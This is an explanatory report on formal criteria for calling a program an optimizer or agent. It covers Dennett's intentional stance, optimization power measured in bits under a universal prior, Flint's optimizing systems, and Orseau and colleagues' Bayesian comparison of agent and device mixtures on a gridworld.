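# Formal criteria for finding optimizers in programs under a universal prior

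## What would it mean for a program to be an optimizer?

An optimizer, loosely, is a system that steers towards a goal. Most people would count chess programs and foraging animals as optimizers but not falling stones, and they disagree about thermostats. Agent foundations, the field that tries to define agents and goals mathematically, has no accepted definition that improves on this. According to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the problem, people mostly feel that they know an optimizer when they see one. The formal attempts combine utility functions with algorithmic probability. A utility function represents the goal by assigning a score to each outcome or history. Algorithmic probability, which gives short programs more weight than long ones, measures how much the goal explains.

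*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes three motivating examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The first is a falling stone. Newtonian physics directly gives its parabolic path, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves unexplained why it takes that path and no other. The second, a thermostat, is a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network consists mostly of a long list of arbitrary-looking weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

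*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses prediction to address when "it pursues this goal" describes a system better than "it follows this rule". The opponent of a chess computer can predict its next move from the machine's physical state (the physical stance), from its program (the design stance), or by working out which move would be most rational given the rules, the goal and the information available to it (the intentional stance). The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in the first two ways. For Dennett, it made no difference whether the computer "really" has desires, because the calculation is the same whatever one calls the goals and information ascribed to it.

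Dennett (1981) notes in *True Believers* that if correct prediction were enough, everything would be an intentional system. A lectern could be said to believe it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to desire above all to stay there, and it does stay put, as a rational agent with that belief and desire would. Dennett answers that this attribution adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and tailored the desire to fit. In chess, the same strategy cuts a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks more specifically that the attribution unify different behaviours. An animal seeks food in many ways, set off by different sensory inputs, and physiology alone is unlikely to reveal what those behaviours have in common, but "It is looking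 for food" unifies them. By that test, describing a simple thermostat as having a goal adds little, because one mechanism already accounts for its behaviour.

The usefulness of a goal description might be a fact about the system, or it might reflect the limits of the observer. Dennett holds that observers are free to choose a stance, but that the
success of a stance is objective. He imagines Martian physicists who can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order. They would still miss something real, namely that indefinitely many other movements would have placed the same order. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measure of it indicates only how well some formal model fits the system. Dennett also ties goals to the success of a model, so the remaining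 disagreement is over whether there is a non-arbitrary standard for a good fit. The formal work tries to use program length as that standard.

### Policies, environments and expected utility

A program is a finite string of instructions for a fixed computer. Fed with observations one at a time, it produces actions, and so it implements a policy: a rule that gives the next action, or probabilities for it, from the history of observations and actions so far. Different programs can implement the same policy. An environment works the other way round and gives probabilities for the next observation from the history. A utility function U scores histories. The expected utility of a policy π in an environment μ is the average score of the histories that the two generate together:

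E[U | π, μ] = Σ P(h | π, μ) · U(h), summed over all histories h.

Orseau and colleagues use a version in which the utility function assigns a value between 0 and 1 at every step, and later values count for less.

In an example made up for this report, a heater has two possible readings, cold and warm, and two actions, heat and off. Heating a cold room makes it warm with probability 0.9, and heating a warm room keeps it warm. With the heater off, a cold room stays cold, and a warm room stays warm with probability 0.8. The utility function gives 1 point for each step that ends warm and deducts 0.3 for each step of heating. The room starts cold, and the run lasts two steps.

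The thermostat rule heats in the first step, for an average of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. In the second step the room is warm nine times in ten, the heater stays off, and the step is worth 0.8; otherwise the rule heats again, for 0.6. The second step therefore contributes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, and the total is 1.38. Here are the four rules that look only at the current reading:

| Rule | If cold | If warm | Expected utility |
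|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | heat | off | 1.38 |
| Always heat | heat | heat | 1.29 |
| Always off | off | off | 0 |
| Perverse | off | heat | 0 |

No other policy scores higher than the thermostat rule's 1.38, so the rule is optimal for this utility function. But only the environment and the utility function connect the rule to temperature. Dennett points out that the same control mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

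### Every policy maximises something

It would be natural to define an optimizer as a program whose policy maximises the expected value of some utility function. This definition excludes nothing. Take the perverse rule, which shuts off the heater in a cold room and runs it in a warm one, and define a new utility function: score 1 if every action in the history is the one that the perverse rule prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The perverse rule now earns 1, the maximum, in any environment at all. A policy that has any chance of acting differently earns less. The recipe works for every deterministic policy π:

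U_π(h) = 1 if each action in h is the action π gives after the history before it, and 0 otherwise.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, with a utility function that rewards whatever twitches it makes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that for any single history of behaviour, some utility function ranks that history above all others, so an observer who has seen only one stretch of behaviour can't identify an optimizer just by finding a utility function that fits.

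Coherence arguments hold that an agent with consistent preferences must act as if it maximised expected utility, and some people had concluded that capable agents must therefore be goal-directed. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed this inference. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function and some behaviours are not goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts the argument as technically sound but maintains that it overlooks a connection between coherence and goals.

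Policies that randomise need a small amendment (worked out here). Expected utility is an average, so a policy that tosses a coin between two actions can never score higher than the better of the two. It can still be among the best if the utility function gives equal scores to the actions the policy randomises over and lower scores to the rest. A utility function that gives every history the same score makes every policy optimal.

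One possible repair is to let the utility function depend only on the state of the world, not on the actions that led there. In the heater example, suppose the room may start either cold or warm and utility depends only on temperature. The perverse rule then fails if warm scores higher, because it leaves a cold room cold, and also fails if cold scores higher, because it heats a warm one. It is optimal only if both temperatures score the same, but the restriction still allows such a constant utility function. It also depends on how the state is defined. If the state includes a record of past actions, the restriction no longer rules out U_π.

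The other repair allows every utility function but penalizes each one by the length of its description. Writing down U_π requires writing down π, so this "goal" is a copy of the behaviour with a reward attached, and it has the same defect as the lectern's desire to stay put. "Win at Go", however, is much shorter than the behaviour it accounts for. Making that difference exact requires a measure of length that does not depend on the describer's preferences.

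### Program length and the universal prior

Kolmogorov complexity is the usual candidate for measuring complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run every program. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, contrasts a string with the short description "32 repetitions of '01'" with a patternless one that nobody can describe more briefly than by writing it out. The definition also applies to policies and utility functions encoded as strings. No program computes K exactly, but it can be approximated from above.

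Changing the universal machine shifts K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every x. This is because any universal machine can run a program that simulates any other. Putting that simulator in front of a program for the second machine gives a program for the first, longer by the length of the simulator, and the same works in reverse. Hutter describes this result, the invariance theorem, as often regarded as the birth of the field. The constant is negligible for long strings, but it can decide the outcome when comparing one short goal with one short rule.

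To turn program lengths into probabilities, suppose that the machine reads its program from a tape of fair coin tosses. A particular program of length ℓ then has probability 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its probability. The machine reads the tape in one direction and each program marks its own end, so no program is the beginning of another and the probabilities add up to at most 1. This assignment is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. The prior probability that the output begins with x is the sum of 2^−ℓ over all programs whose output begins with x. The shortest programs dominate this sum, so it is roughly 2^−K(x).

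Bayes' rule updates the weight of each hypothesis by multiplying its prior weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescaling. In the heater example, suppose that the thermostat rule takes 10 bits to write and "toss a fair coin for every action" takes 5 (these lengths are invented for illustration). Before any observation, the odds favor the coin by 2^5, or 32 to 1. Each action that agrees with the thermostat rule had probability 1 under that rule and one half under the coin, so each doubles the odds in favor of the rule. After five such actions the two hypotheses have equal weight, and after fifteen the odds favor the rule by 1,024 to 1.

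Prediction with the universal prior uses every hypothesis at once, weighted in this way. Orseau and colleagues apply the idea to systems that take inputs x and return outputs y. They call a system described directly by its input-output rule a device, and the weighted sum of all computable devices is the device mixture M_d. Since M_d contains every device d with weight 2^−ℓ(d), it can never give the observed outputs less than that share of the probability d gives them:

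M_d(y | x) ≥ 2^−ℓ(d) · d(y | x).

This property is called domination. If predictions are scored by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of d by at most ℓ(d) bits, however long the run. For the 10-bit thermostat rule, the mixture can incur at most 10 bits of surprise in total, so if it incurs all 10 in the first million steps, none remain for the second million. The mixture therefore eventually predicts any computable behaviour almost perfectly, without knowing in advance which program produces it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves the matching result for random sequences: if a computable probability law generates the data, the expected prediction error summed over all time is at most minus the logarithm of that law's prior weight.

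Many programs can express the same hypothesis, so its weight can be defined either as 2^−K, where K is the length of its shortest description, or as the sum of the weights of all the programs that express it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* shows that both definitions lead to the same predictions up to a constant factor. However, only the weights based on K stay the same up to a constant factor when the universal machine changes. This difference hardly matters for forecasting, but it matters when judging how much weight to give the hypothesis that a program pursues a particular goal, so an answer has to specify which definition it uses.

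Redescribing a policy π as the pursuit of the trivial utility function U_π shortens its description by at most a constant (the argument is worked out here). A program for U_π can consist of a program for π plus a fixed set of instructions that compare actions, so K(U_π) is at most K(π) plus a constant. K(U_π) also cannot be much smaller than the length of a description of the behaviour, because anyone who has U_π can recover the actions by checking at each step which one keeps the score at 1. Attributing a goal to a policy is useful when the goal's description, together with whatever it takes to turn goals into actions, is shorter than the policy's.

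### Outcome, policy or computation

"Optimizer" can refer to different things, depending on whether one looks at the outcome, the policy the system follows, or the computation that produces the policy.

A test on outcomes asks whether the world ended up in an unusually good state by some standard. *Defining optimization* lists cases in which such a test gives odd results. A bottle cap sharply narrows where the water can go, but few people would call it an optimizer. A dynamical system with an attractor, a state towards which nearby trajectories converge, behaves as though it had a target. *Defining optimization* counts attractors as optimizers, despite the awkwardness, and reserves the word "agent" for a more interesting class. Outcome tests also have a triviality problem, since one can always claim that whatever happened was the system's target.

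A policy test covers what the system would do across the situations it might meet. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) compares a policy with a family of models that pursue a given utility function at every level of competence, so an agent need not be perfect to count as goal-directed. The comparison in effect measures how unlikely it is that the policy's performance is an accident. A policy that reliably achieves the worst possible score can therefore count as just as goal-directed as one that achieves the best. The paper notes that changing the measure's sign for policies that do worse than random would remove this equivalence.

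Rajcic and Søgaard challenge policy tests with variations on a mouse looking for cheese. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting it as any other. If the mouse is replaced with a stone that cannot move, random and optimal behaviour again coincide, so the stone counts as wanting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure is zero whenever the system cannot affect the utility function, and Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the maximum, so all behaviours tie. A tie at zero seems right for a stone. Rajcic and Søgaard's harder case replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. The mouse makes choices, but they all lead to the same outcome, and whether it "affects" the utility depends on how the modeller represents the situation.

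Tests on the computation examine how the program arrives at its actions. The AlphaGo network reacts to the board without searching ahead, but a program that searches through future positions could in principle choose the same moves, so a policy test has to treat the two alike. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers on the internal activations of models to distinguish goal-directed ones from the rest. What such a classifier counts as goal-directed still depends on the examples its makers labelled. In causal accounts, which *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) attributes to Kenton and colleagues among others, the test is whether the system would have acted differently if its actions had had different consequences. Two programs that behave identically today can differ on this test if only one would adapt to such a change.

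The criteria built on utility functions and program length do not all test the same thing. Optimization power, in its basic form, measures how few of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one that occurred. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices judges a policy from its observed actions, as does the measure proposed by the agent-foundations researcher Vanessa Kosoy. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* describes Kosoy's measure as relying only on a policy's utility and on simplicity priors. A high score for a policy does not tell us how much of the universal prior's weight lies on programs that contain optimizers, because that is a question about computations.

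## How can optimization be counted in bits?

A system that steers well reaches outcomes that would be unlikely if nothing were steering. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this idea into a number in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure needs a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline: a weight for each outcome that represents how likely it would be without any optimization. Take every outcome at least as good as the one the system reached, add up their weights, and report minus the base-2 logarithm:

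OP(x) = −log₂ P(all y with U(y) ≥ U(x)).

The utility function U ranks the options, and the baseline P gives them weights that add up to 1. Each halving of the share of weight on options that rank at least as high as the one being measured adds one bit of optimization.

Suppose the outcomes are the 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, all with equal weight and no ties (the numbers here and below are illustrative). The best string scores −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits, the 32nd-best scores 5, the 512th-best scores 1, and the worst scores 0. Ties lower the score. For example, if strings with more ones are better, the string of ten ones still scores 10 bits, but eleven strings have at least nine ones, so a string with nine ones scores about 6.5.

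The size of the gaps between outcomes does not affect the number of bits. Yudkowsky also applies the measure to plans, ranked by expected utility. With equal weights on the four heater rules of the previous section, the thermostat rule scores 2 bits, "always heat" scores 1 and the other two score 0, although the thermostat rule beats "always heat" by only 0.09.

With equal weights, the score also depends heavily on the size of the space. A machine that prints a thousand ones scores 1,000 bits, while one that prints ten scores only 10, even though the first machine's program is hardly longer. One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the number seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem and left out how many trials the search took.

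### The universal prior as the baseline

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested a different baseline in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020). For a fully general notion of optimization power, he would use some sort of universal prior over policies. Under such a prior, a goal that requires a more complex policy requires more optimization power.

The same substitution works for outcomes. Let m(x) be the total weight of the programs that output x, as in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012).

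To rework the example, suppose that the string of ten zeros and the string of ten ones each have an eighth of the total weight of the 1,024 strings, and that one particular patternless string has 1/8,192. These shares are invented, and the real ones depend on the machine.

| Goal | String reached | Bits, equal weights | Bits, universal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten zeros | ten zeros | 10 | 3 |
| The patternless string | the patternless string | 10 | 13 |
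| Either of these two | the patternless string | 9 | just under 3 |
| As many ones as possible | any with nine ones | 6.5 | under 3 |

Two outcomes that satisfy a goal equally well always count for the same number of bits under that goal. The patternless string therefore counts for 13 bits only under a goal that no simple string satisfies equally well.

The universal prior also keeps the score finite. Any outcome x is at least as good as itself, so the share in the formula is at least m(x). The shortest program for x is one of the programs that output x, so m(x) is at least 2^−K(x). Together:

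OP(x) ≤ −log₂ m(x) ≤ K(x).

Conversely, K(x) exceeds −log₂ m(x) by at most a constant. This is the Coding Theorem, which *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* credits to Leonid Levin. So when x is the single best outcome, its optimization power equals K(x) up to a constant.

Equal weights give no such guarantee on an infinite set (the examples are worked out here). No probability distribution gives every whole number the same weight, but one can take the share of numbers up to N that meet the goal and let N grow. "Reach a multiple of 8" then counts as 3 bits. "Reach the number 7" counts as infinitely many, because its share, 1/N, shrinks to zero. For "reach a number with an even count of binary digits", the share keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds as N grows, so the measure has no value. Under the universal prior, the weights have a finite sum, and reaching 7 counts as at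 most K(7) bits.

This report also derives two further bounds. The first uses the fact that the universal distribution dominates every computable one, which Grünwald and Vitányi state in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. If a k-bit program computes another baseline, the score under the universal baseline can exceed the score under that one by at most about k bits. The universal score can also be far lower, as it is for the thousand ones.

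The second bound applies when a short program can list all the outcomes, the list is finite, and U is computable. Another program can then score every outcome on the list and print the best. Its length is K(U) plus a constant, so no outcome can have more than K(U) plus a constant bits. Unfortunately, this means a puzzle with a short statement yields few bits even if solving it takes a million years of search, because the universal prior depends on a program's length and not its running time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected on similar grounds that, since a program can now play perfect checkers, playing checkers would seem to require no optimization power.

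Another problem, raised in a reply to Hubinger, is that a policy can count as simple even if it fills trillions of pages. If someone in a very simple universe writes the policy down in a prominent place, a short program can produce it by simulating that universe and pointing to the spot. Kosoy replied that with a fixed utility function and prior, Hubinger's proposal is essentially the version of her measure of goal-directed intelligence that ignores computing time. She recommended correcting for the complexity of the utility function when comparing goals, and Hubinger agreed.

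### The choice of goal and baseline

The formula takes the goal as given. Yudkowsky imagines thirty coin tosses that produce a random-looking sequence, and asks how anyone could know that no mind wanted exactly that sequence. A goal that ranks the sequence first gives it 30 bits against a baseline of fair tosses, but takes about 30 bits to write down. His test is whether stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is shortens the total description of what happens. He also requires that there be no better description that leaves out optimization. A coin that always lands heads fails this requirement, because "it always lands heads" is enough.

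A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimizer than it looks. Yudkowsky says the measure can be used directly in Bayes' rule, since it gives the improbability of doing this well without optimization. One commenter compared this to a fallacy about p-values. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the actual outcome under both hypotheses, not the probability of that outcome or anything better under one of them. If any optimizer in the situation would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though the chance of doing that well by luck was 1 in 1,024. The objection seems right, and it means the score cannot replace a comparison with an explicit hypothesis about the optimizer.

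The baseline is harder to settle than the goal. A one-in-a-million result is usually said to be worth 19.9 bits, but *How to measure optimisation power* raises the question of what exactly a million random tries are. Alex Altair's *Draft* (2023) of an introduction to optimization gives the example of a rocket that carries samples from another planet back to Earth. The baseline could spread the rocket evenly over all the space that contains both planets, or only over the orbits that its fuel allows from its starting point. Arrival is more likely under the second baseline, so the score is lower. Altair concludes that there is not always an objective choice of baseline, and that the number depends on what one wants to measure against.

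People's intuitive baselines also change. Yudkowsky suggests that humans give no credit for solutions they find obvious, even ones that would be very hard for a chimpanzee. He gives this as one reason why people said in 2008 that AI had made no progress.

An observer's own predictions don't work as the baseline for counting bits, because an observer who knows the agent's aim already expects it to succeed. *Meaning and Agency*, in a passage quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you expect to arrive because you know your friend is trying to get there. To make the arrival surprising, you have to forget your friend's aim and keep everything else you believe, which you can only do once you know where the agent is. *Meaning and Agency* therefore concludes that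 the measure can be used to check agents already located, but not to find them. The universal prior avoids this circularity because it is fixed in advance, but it ignores everything the observer knows about the situation.

### Attempts to improve the measure

*Optimisation Measures* itself lists seven properties that one might want. The score should:

- vary continuously with the probabilities and utilities
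- stay the same if one multiplies all utilities by a positive number
- stay the same if one adds a constant to all utilities
- be zero if expected utility is the same as under the baseline
- rise whenever expected utility rises
- average out, so that a mixture of two probability distributions gets the matching mixture of their scores
- be "interesting and not weird".

The post proves that any measure satisfying the first six conditions is just expected utility, rescaled and shifted so that the baseline scores zero.

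Yudkowsky's measure fails the first, fourth and fifth. Three equally weighted outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 show why it fails the fifth. Reaching the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the best and the worst has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits on average. Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants to measure. A commenter pointed out that robbing someone and getting away with it may pay less than a menial job and still be harder to do.

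The researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the sixth property. He defines the amount of optimization as the smallest change to the baseline that achieves at least as much expected utility. The size of the change is given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The proposal satisfies the first five properties but has an odd consequence (worked out here). As the post writes it, the divergence is infinite whenever the new distribution rules out something that the baseline allows, so reaching the single best of the 1,024 strings for certain would count as infinite optimization. Reversing the direction of the divergence gives 10 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's measure.

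Hubinger's second formula scores a whole system instead of a single action. It compares the system with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of the baseline's actions. If the system does as well as a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024, it has 10 bits of optimization power. Hubinger defines q as the smallest fraction at which the quantilizer does at least as well as the system. But lowering q never makes the quantilizer do worse, so q should apparently be the largest such fraction.

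### Bottle caps, livers and basins

None of these formulas identifies what did the optimizing. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018), the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argues against definitions under which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. He counts Yudkowsky's definition among them. His first counterexample is a bottle cap, which is just a rigid object but keeps water in the bottle far more reliably than a loose cap or no cap would.

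Filan admits that this isn't his best case, because Yudkowsky also requires that no simpler description be available, and "a rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler. His other case is his own liver, which is complex and hard to describe. His bank balance would be much lower without his liver, but it still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing it.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes Filan playing Go and trying to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo would take over if Filan played badly or vanished. Removing Filan would raise his side's chance of winning, but he is not optimizing to lose.

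Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses neither a baseline nor a separate optimizer. Flint calls a whole physical system an optimizing system if it tends to move from any point in a wide set of configurations (the basin of attraction) to a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. His first example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still converges on the same answer. A ball in a valley also qualifies, since it rolls to the bottom even after a push. A billiard table does not qualify, because moving one ball during play changes where they all come to rest.

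The bottle cap meets neither condition. The configurations with all the water inside are both the basin and the target, so the target is no smaller than the basin. And if one water molecule gets outside, nothing tends to bring it back. Flint says of the liver that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, but that the question of which part does the optimizing need not have an answer, just as the question of whether the planet or the star does the orbiting need not have one. Filan thinks the definition also handles his Go game, at least against a weaker opponent.

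Yudkowsky's measure uses only the final outcome and the baseline, whereas Flint's definition depends on what would have happened from other starting points and after other disturbances. Flint's definition requires no prior over programs, but it does require some way to compare the sizes of sets. For example, he counts the universe as at most an extremely weak optimizing system because, although it drifts towards disorder, disordered configurations make up almost all the possible ones. A commenter on Hubinger's post suggested combining the two approaches by asking which percentile of a prior distribution a system tends to evolve towards.

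Flint's definition places the ball in its valley and a robot that carries the ball there on the same scale. The robot ranks higher because it can overcome more obstacles. Filan instead wanted a definition that one could check against an algorithm's source code without running it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

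## When does a goal explain behaviour better than a general program?

To use Bayes' rule to judge whether a system has a goal, we need to know how likely its behaviour is if it pursues some goal and how likely it is if it doesn't. Optimization power doesn't provide either probability. Orseau and colleagues calculate both from a record of the system's inputs and outputs. They build on work by Baker and colleagues, who inferred people's goals from their actions by assuming that people plan rationally. Baker and colleagues' method finds the most likely goal, but it can't be used to determine whether the system has a goal at all.

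### The two mixtures and the posterior

A device d, as before, predicts each output y directly from the inputs x and the outputs so far. An agent hypothesis starts from a utility function u, and a fixed procedure turns u into a policy π_u. Either kind of hypothesis gives a probability to the whole sequence of outputs, and a weighted sum combines each kind into a single hypothesis:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x), summed over all devices d

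M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x), summed over all utility functions u.

M_d is the device mixture and M_g is the agent mixture. The weights within each mixture add up to 1, so its hypotheses share a fixed total weight. Suppose one device among a thousand equally weighted ones predicts the behaviour perfectly, and the others give it almost no chance. The mixture then gives the behaviour a probability of about 1/1,000. A large family of hypotheses is more likely than a small one to contain a perfect fit, but each hypothesis in it has less weight on average.

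Orseau and colleagues give each mixture a prior probability of one half and assume that nothing else could have produced the behaviour. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(agent | y, x) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The posterior probability of a single goal u is w_u · π_u / (M_d + M_g), so the same calculation also gives the most probable goal.

### How a utility function becomes a prediction

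Predicting behaviour from a goal requires an environment and an assumption about how well the system pursues the goal. The value of an action is the expected utility at the next step plus the discounted value of everything that follows, assuming the agent keeps choosing well. The best actions are those with the highest value, and there may be several.

To allow for mistakes, the model includes an error rate ε. If k of the A available actions are best, the agent takes each of those with probability (1 − ε)/k and each of the others with probability ε/(A − k). The observer doesn't know ε, so the paper treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely and averages over them. The integral has a closed form. For a run of T steps, of which T⁺ were best actions,

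π_u(y | x) = ∏ 1/k (over the best actions) × ∏ 1/(A − k) (over the mistakes) × 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)],

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T.

The first factor accounts for ties. If two moves are equally good, the goal doesn't determine which one the agent will choose, so each gets half the probability. The second factor splits the probability equally among the possible mistakes, because the goal doesn't determine which mistake the agent will make either. The third accounts for not knowing the error rate. It treats every number of best actions from 0 to T as equally likely, and then every arrangement of them as equally likely.

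In an example calculated for this report, a run has ten steps, each with four possible moves, exactly one of which is best. A run with no mistakes has probability 1/11. A particular run with one mistake has probability 1/330, and one with five has probability 1/673,596, which is still slightly higher than the 1/1,048,576 from blind guessing.

The first factor also handles the utility function that gives every history the same score. All four moves are then best at every step, so every policy fits the goal. Each move gets a probability of one quarter, and the resulting predictions are slightly worse than blind guessing.

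The formula also gives a run of ten mistakes out of ten a probability of 1/649,539, which is higher than for five mistakes (this and the following results are also worked out here). Where two of the four moves are best, a run of nothing but mistakes is exactly as probable as a run with none. So on open ground, a creature that always flees from something diagonally across from it counts as pursuing that thing just as strongly as a creature that approaches it. Fleeing may well be goal-directed, but the formula attributes the wrong goal. This happens because ε ranges up to 1, where the agent never takes a best action. In the standard version of this error model, a mistake is a random choice among all the actions, so even the worst possible agent chooses at random. Orseau and colleagues departed from the standard version so they could integrate over ε.

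### Four balloons on a grid

The experiments use a small grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) at fixed positions. A triangle can move up, down, left or right. The experimenters choose its path, then calculate the path's probability under each mixture.

The agent mixture contains four goals, one per balloon, each with a weight of one quarter. Under each goal, reaching its balloon earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Later rewards count for less, so the best moves are those that begin a shortest route to that balloon.

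A device's only inputs are the contents of the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of the four colours) and the triangle's last move. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. A deterministic device assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are 4²⁴ such devices, on the order of 10¹⁴. One of them turns when it faces a wall and otherwise keeps going.

The device mixture also includes rules that randomise. In each context, every set of probabilities for the four moves starts out equally plausible, and the mixture updates on the moves made there. The probability of a move is then (n + 1)/(N + 4), where n is the number of times the triangle has already made that move in this context and N is the number of previous visits to the context. The first move in a new context has probability 1/4. If the triangle keeps making the same move there, the probability of that move rises to 2/5,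 then 3/6, and so on.

In an example worked out for this report, a triangle that circles a two-by-two block of empty cells uses only four contexts. After 24 moves it has been in each context six times, and the device mixture gives the path a probability of 1/84 per context, or about 1 in 50 million overall. Blind guessing would give the path a probability of about 1 in 280 trillion.

The paper reports the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction. The odds in the last column follow from the reported numbers.

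| Path | Device mixture | Agent mixture | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Follows walls | 26.09 | 43.33 | 31 million to 1 for a device |
| Changes its goal midway | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
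| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

Some machine-read copies of the paper give 20.09 and 45.55 for the wall-following path, a difference of 25.46. But the posterior that Orseau and colleagues report for this path implies a difference of 17.24, which is exactly the difference between 26.09 and 43.33.

In the second row, the device mixture gives the path a probability of e^−18.16, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, and the agent mixture gives it e^−11.31, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The path is therefore e^6.85, or about 944, times as probable under the agent mixture. With equal priors, the posterior probability of an agent is 944/945, or about 0.999. But an observer who thought beforehand that only one system in a thousand was an agent would end up slightly below even odds.

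Circling does badly under every balloon goal because a closed loop takes as many steps away from a balloon as towards it, so about half of the moves are mistakes. The agent mixture has a loss of 37.48 over the 25 steps, which is worse than the 34.66 that blind guessing would give.

The wall-following result is less clear-cut than its odds of 31 million to 1 make it look. Those odds are against the triangle wanting a balloon, and avoiding walls was not among the four goals tested. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one might be tempted to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but they think the impression fades once one notices the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They may be right, but the experiment did not compare those two descriptions.

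The slow route gives stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one. If every step moved the triangle to a new cell, it took 51 steps towards the blue balloon and 15 away from it (worked out here). That is a poor performance, though Orseau and colleagues note that the balloon was hard to reach. Even so, 66 steps provide a lot of evidence, because the posterior measures how confident an observer should be that the system has a goal, not how competently it pursues that goal.

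Neither mixture explains the random path. The paper lists how often the triangle made each move in each context, 99 moves in all. Applying the device formula to those counts, this report calculates a negative log-probability of 141.64, which matches the paper's figure. Blind guessing would give 137.24 for the same moves. The device mixture does worse by 4.4 because it gives probability to habits that the triangle doesn't have. The agent mixture does worse still, and its best-fitting error rate is about 0.6, roughly what chance would produce. The posterior for a device is nevertheless 0.92, because the only alternative is an agent. Judging whether either description is any good requires looking at the two probabilities themselves, not only their ratio.

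### Changing goals midway

Baker and colleagues pointed out that people often change their minds on the way to something. In the fifth path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns round before reaching it and goes to the green one. No single goal explains this well, because half of the journey looks like mistakes. With one fixed goal per run, the agent mixture scores 92.14 against the device mixture's 64.49, so the odds favour a device by about a trillion to one.

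Orseau and colleagues therefore let the goal change. Their switching prior, which they take from work on data compression, assigns probability 1/(t + 1) to a change of goal at step t. After each Bayesian update, every goal keeps a fraction t/(t + 1) of its weight, and the four goals share the remaining 1/(t + 1) equally. A goal that the evidence had nearly ruled out can then regain weight quickly if the triangle starts to pursue it.

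Allowing switches adds little to the score if the goal never changes. The probabilities of not switching multiply to 1/(t + 1), which adds ln(t + 1) to the score, or about 4.1 after 60 steps. A switch at step 30 adds about ln 31 + ln 4, or 4.8. In the experiment, allowing switches reduced the agent mixture's score by almost 62, from 92.14 to 30.30.

Allowing a system's goals to change does not let goals explain every behaviour, because each change carries a penalty (worked out here). Guessing one of four moves blindly carries a penalty of ln 4, while switching goals carries a penalty of ln 4 plus ln(t + 1), so an explanation that needs a new goal for every move does worse than guessing. Orseau and colleagues say informally that a system can change its goals and still count as an agent as long as it does so rarely.

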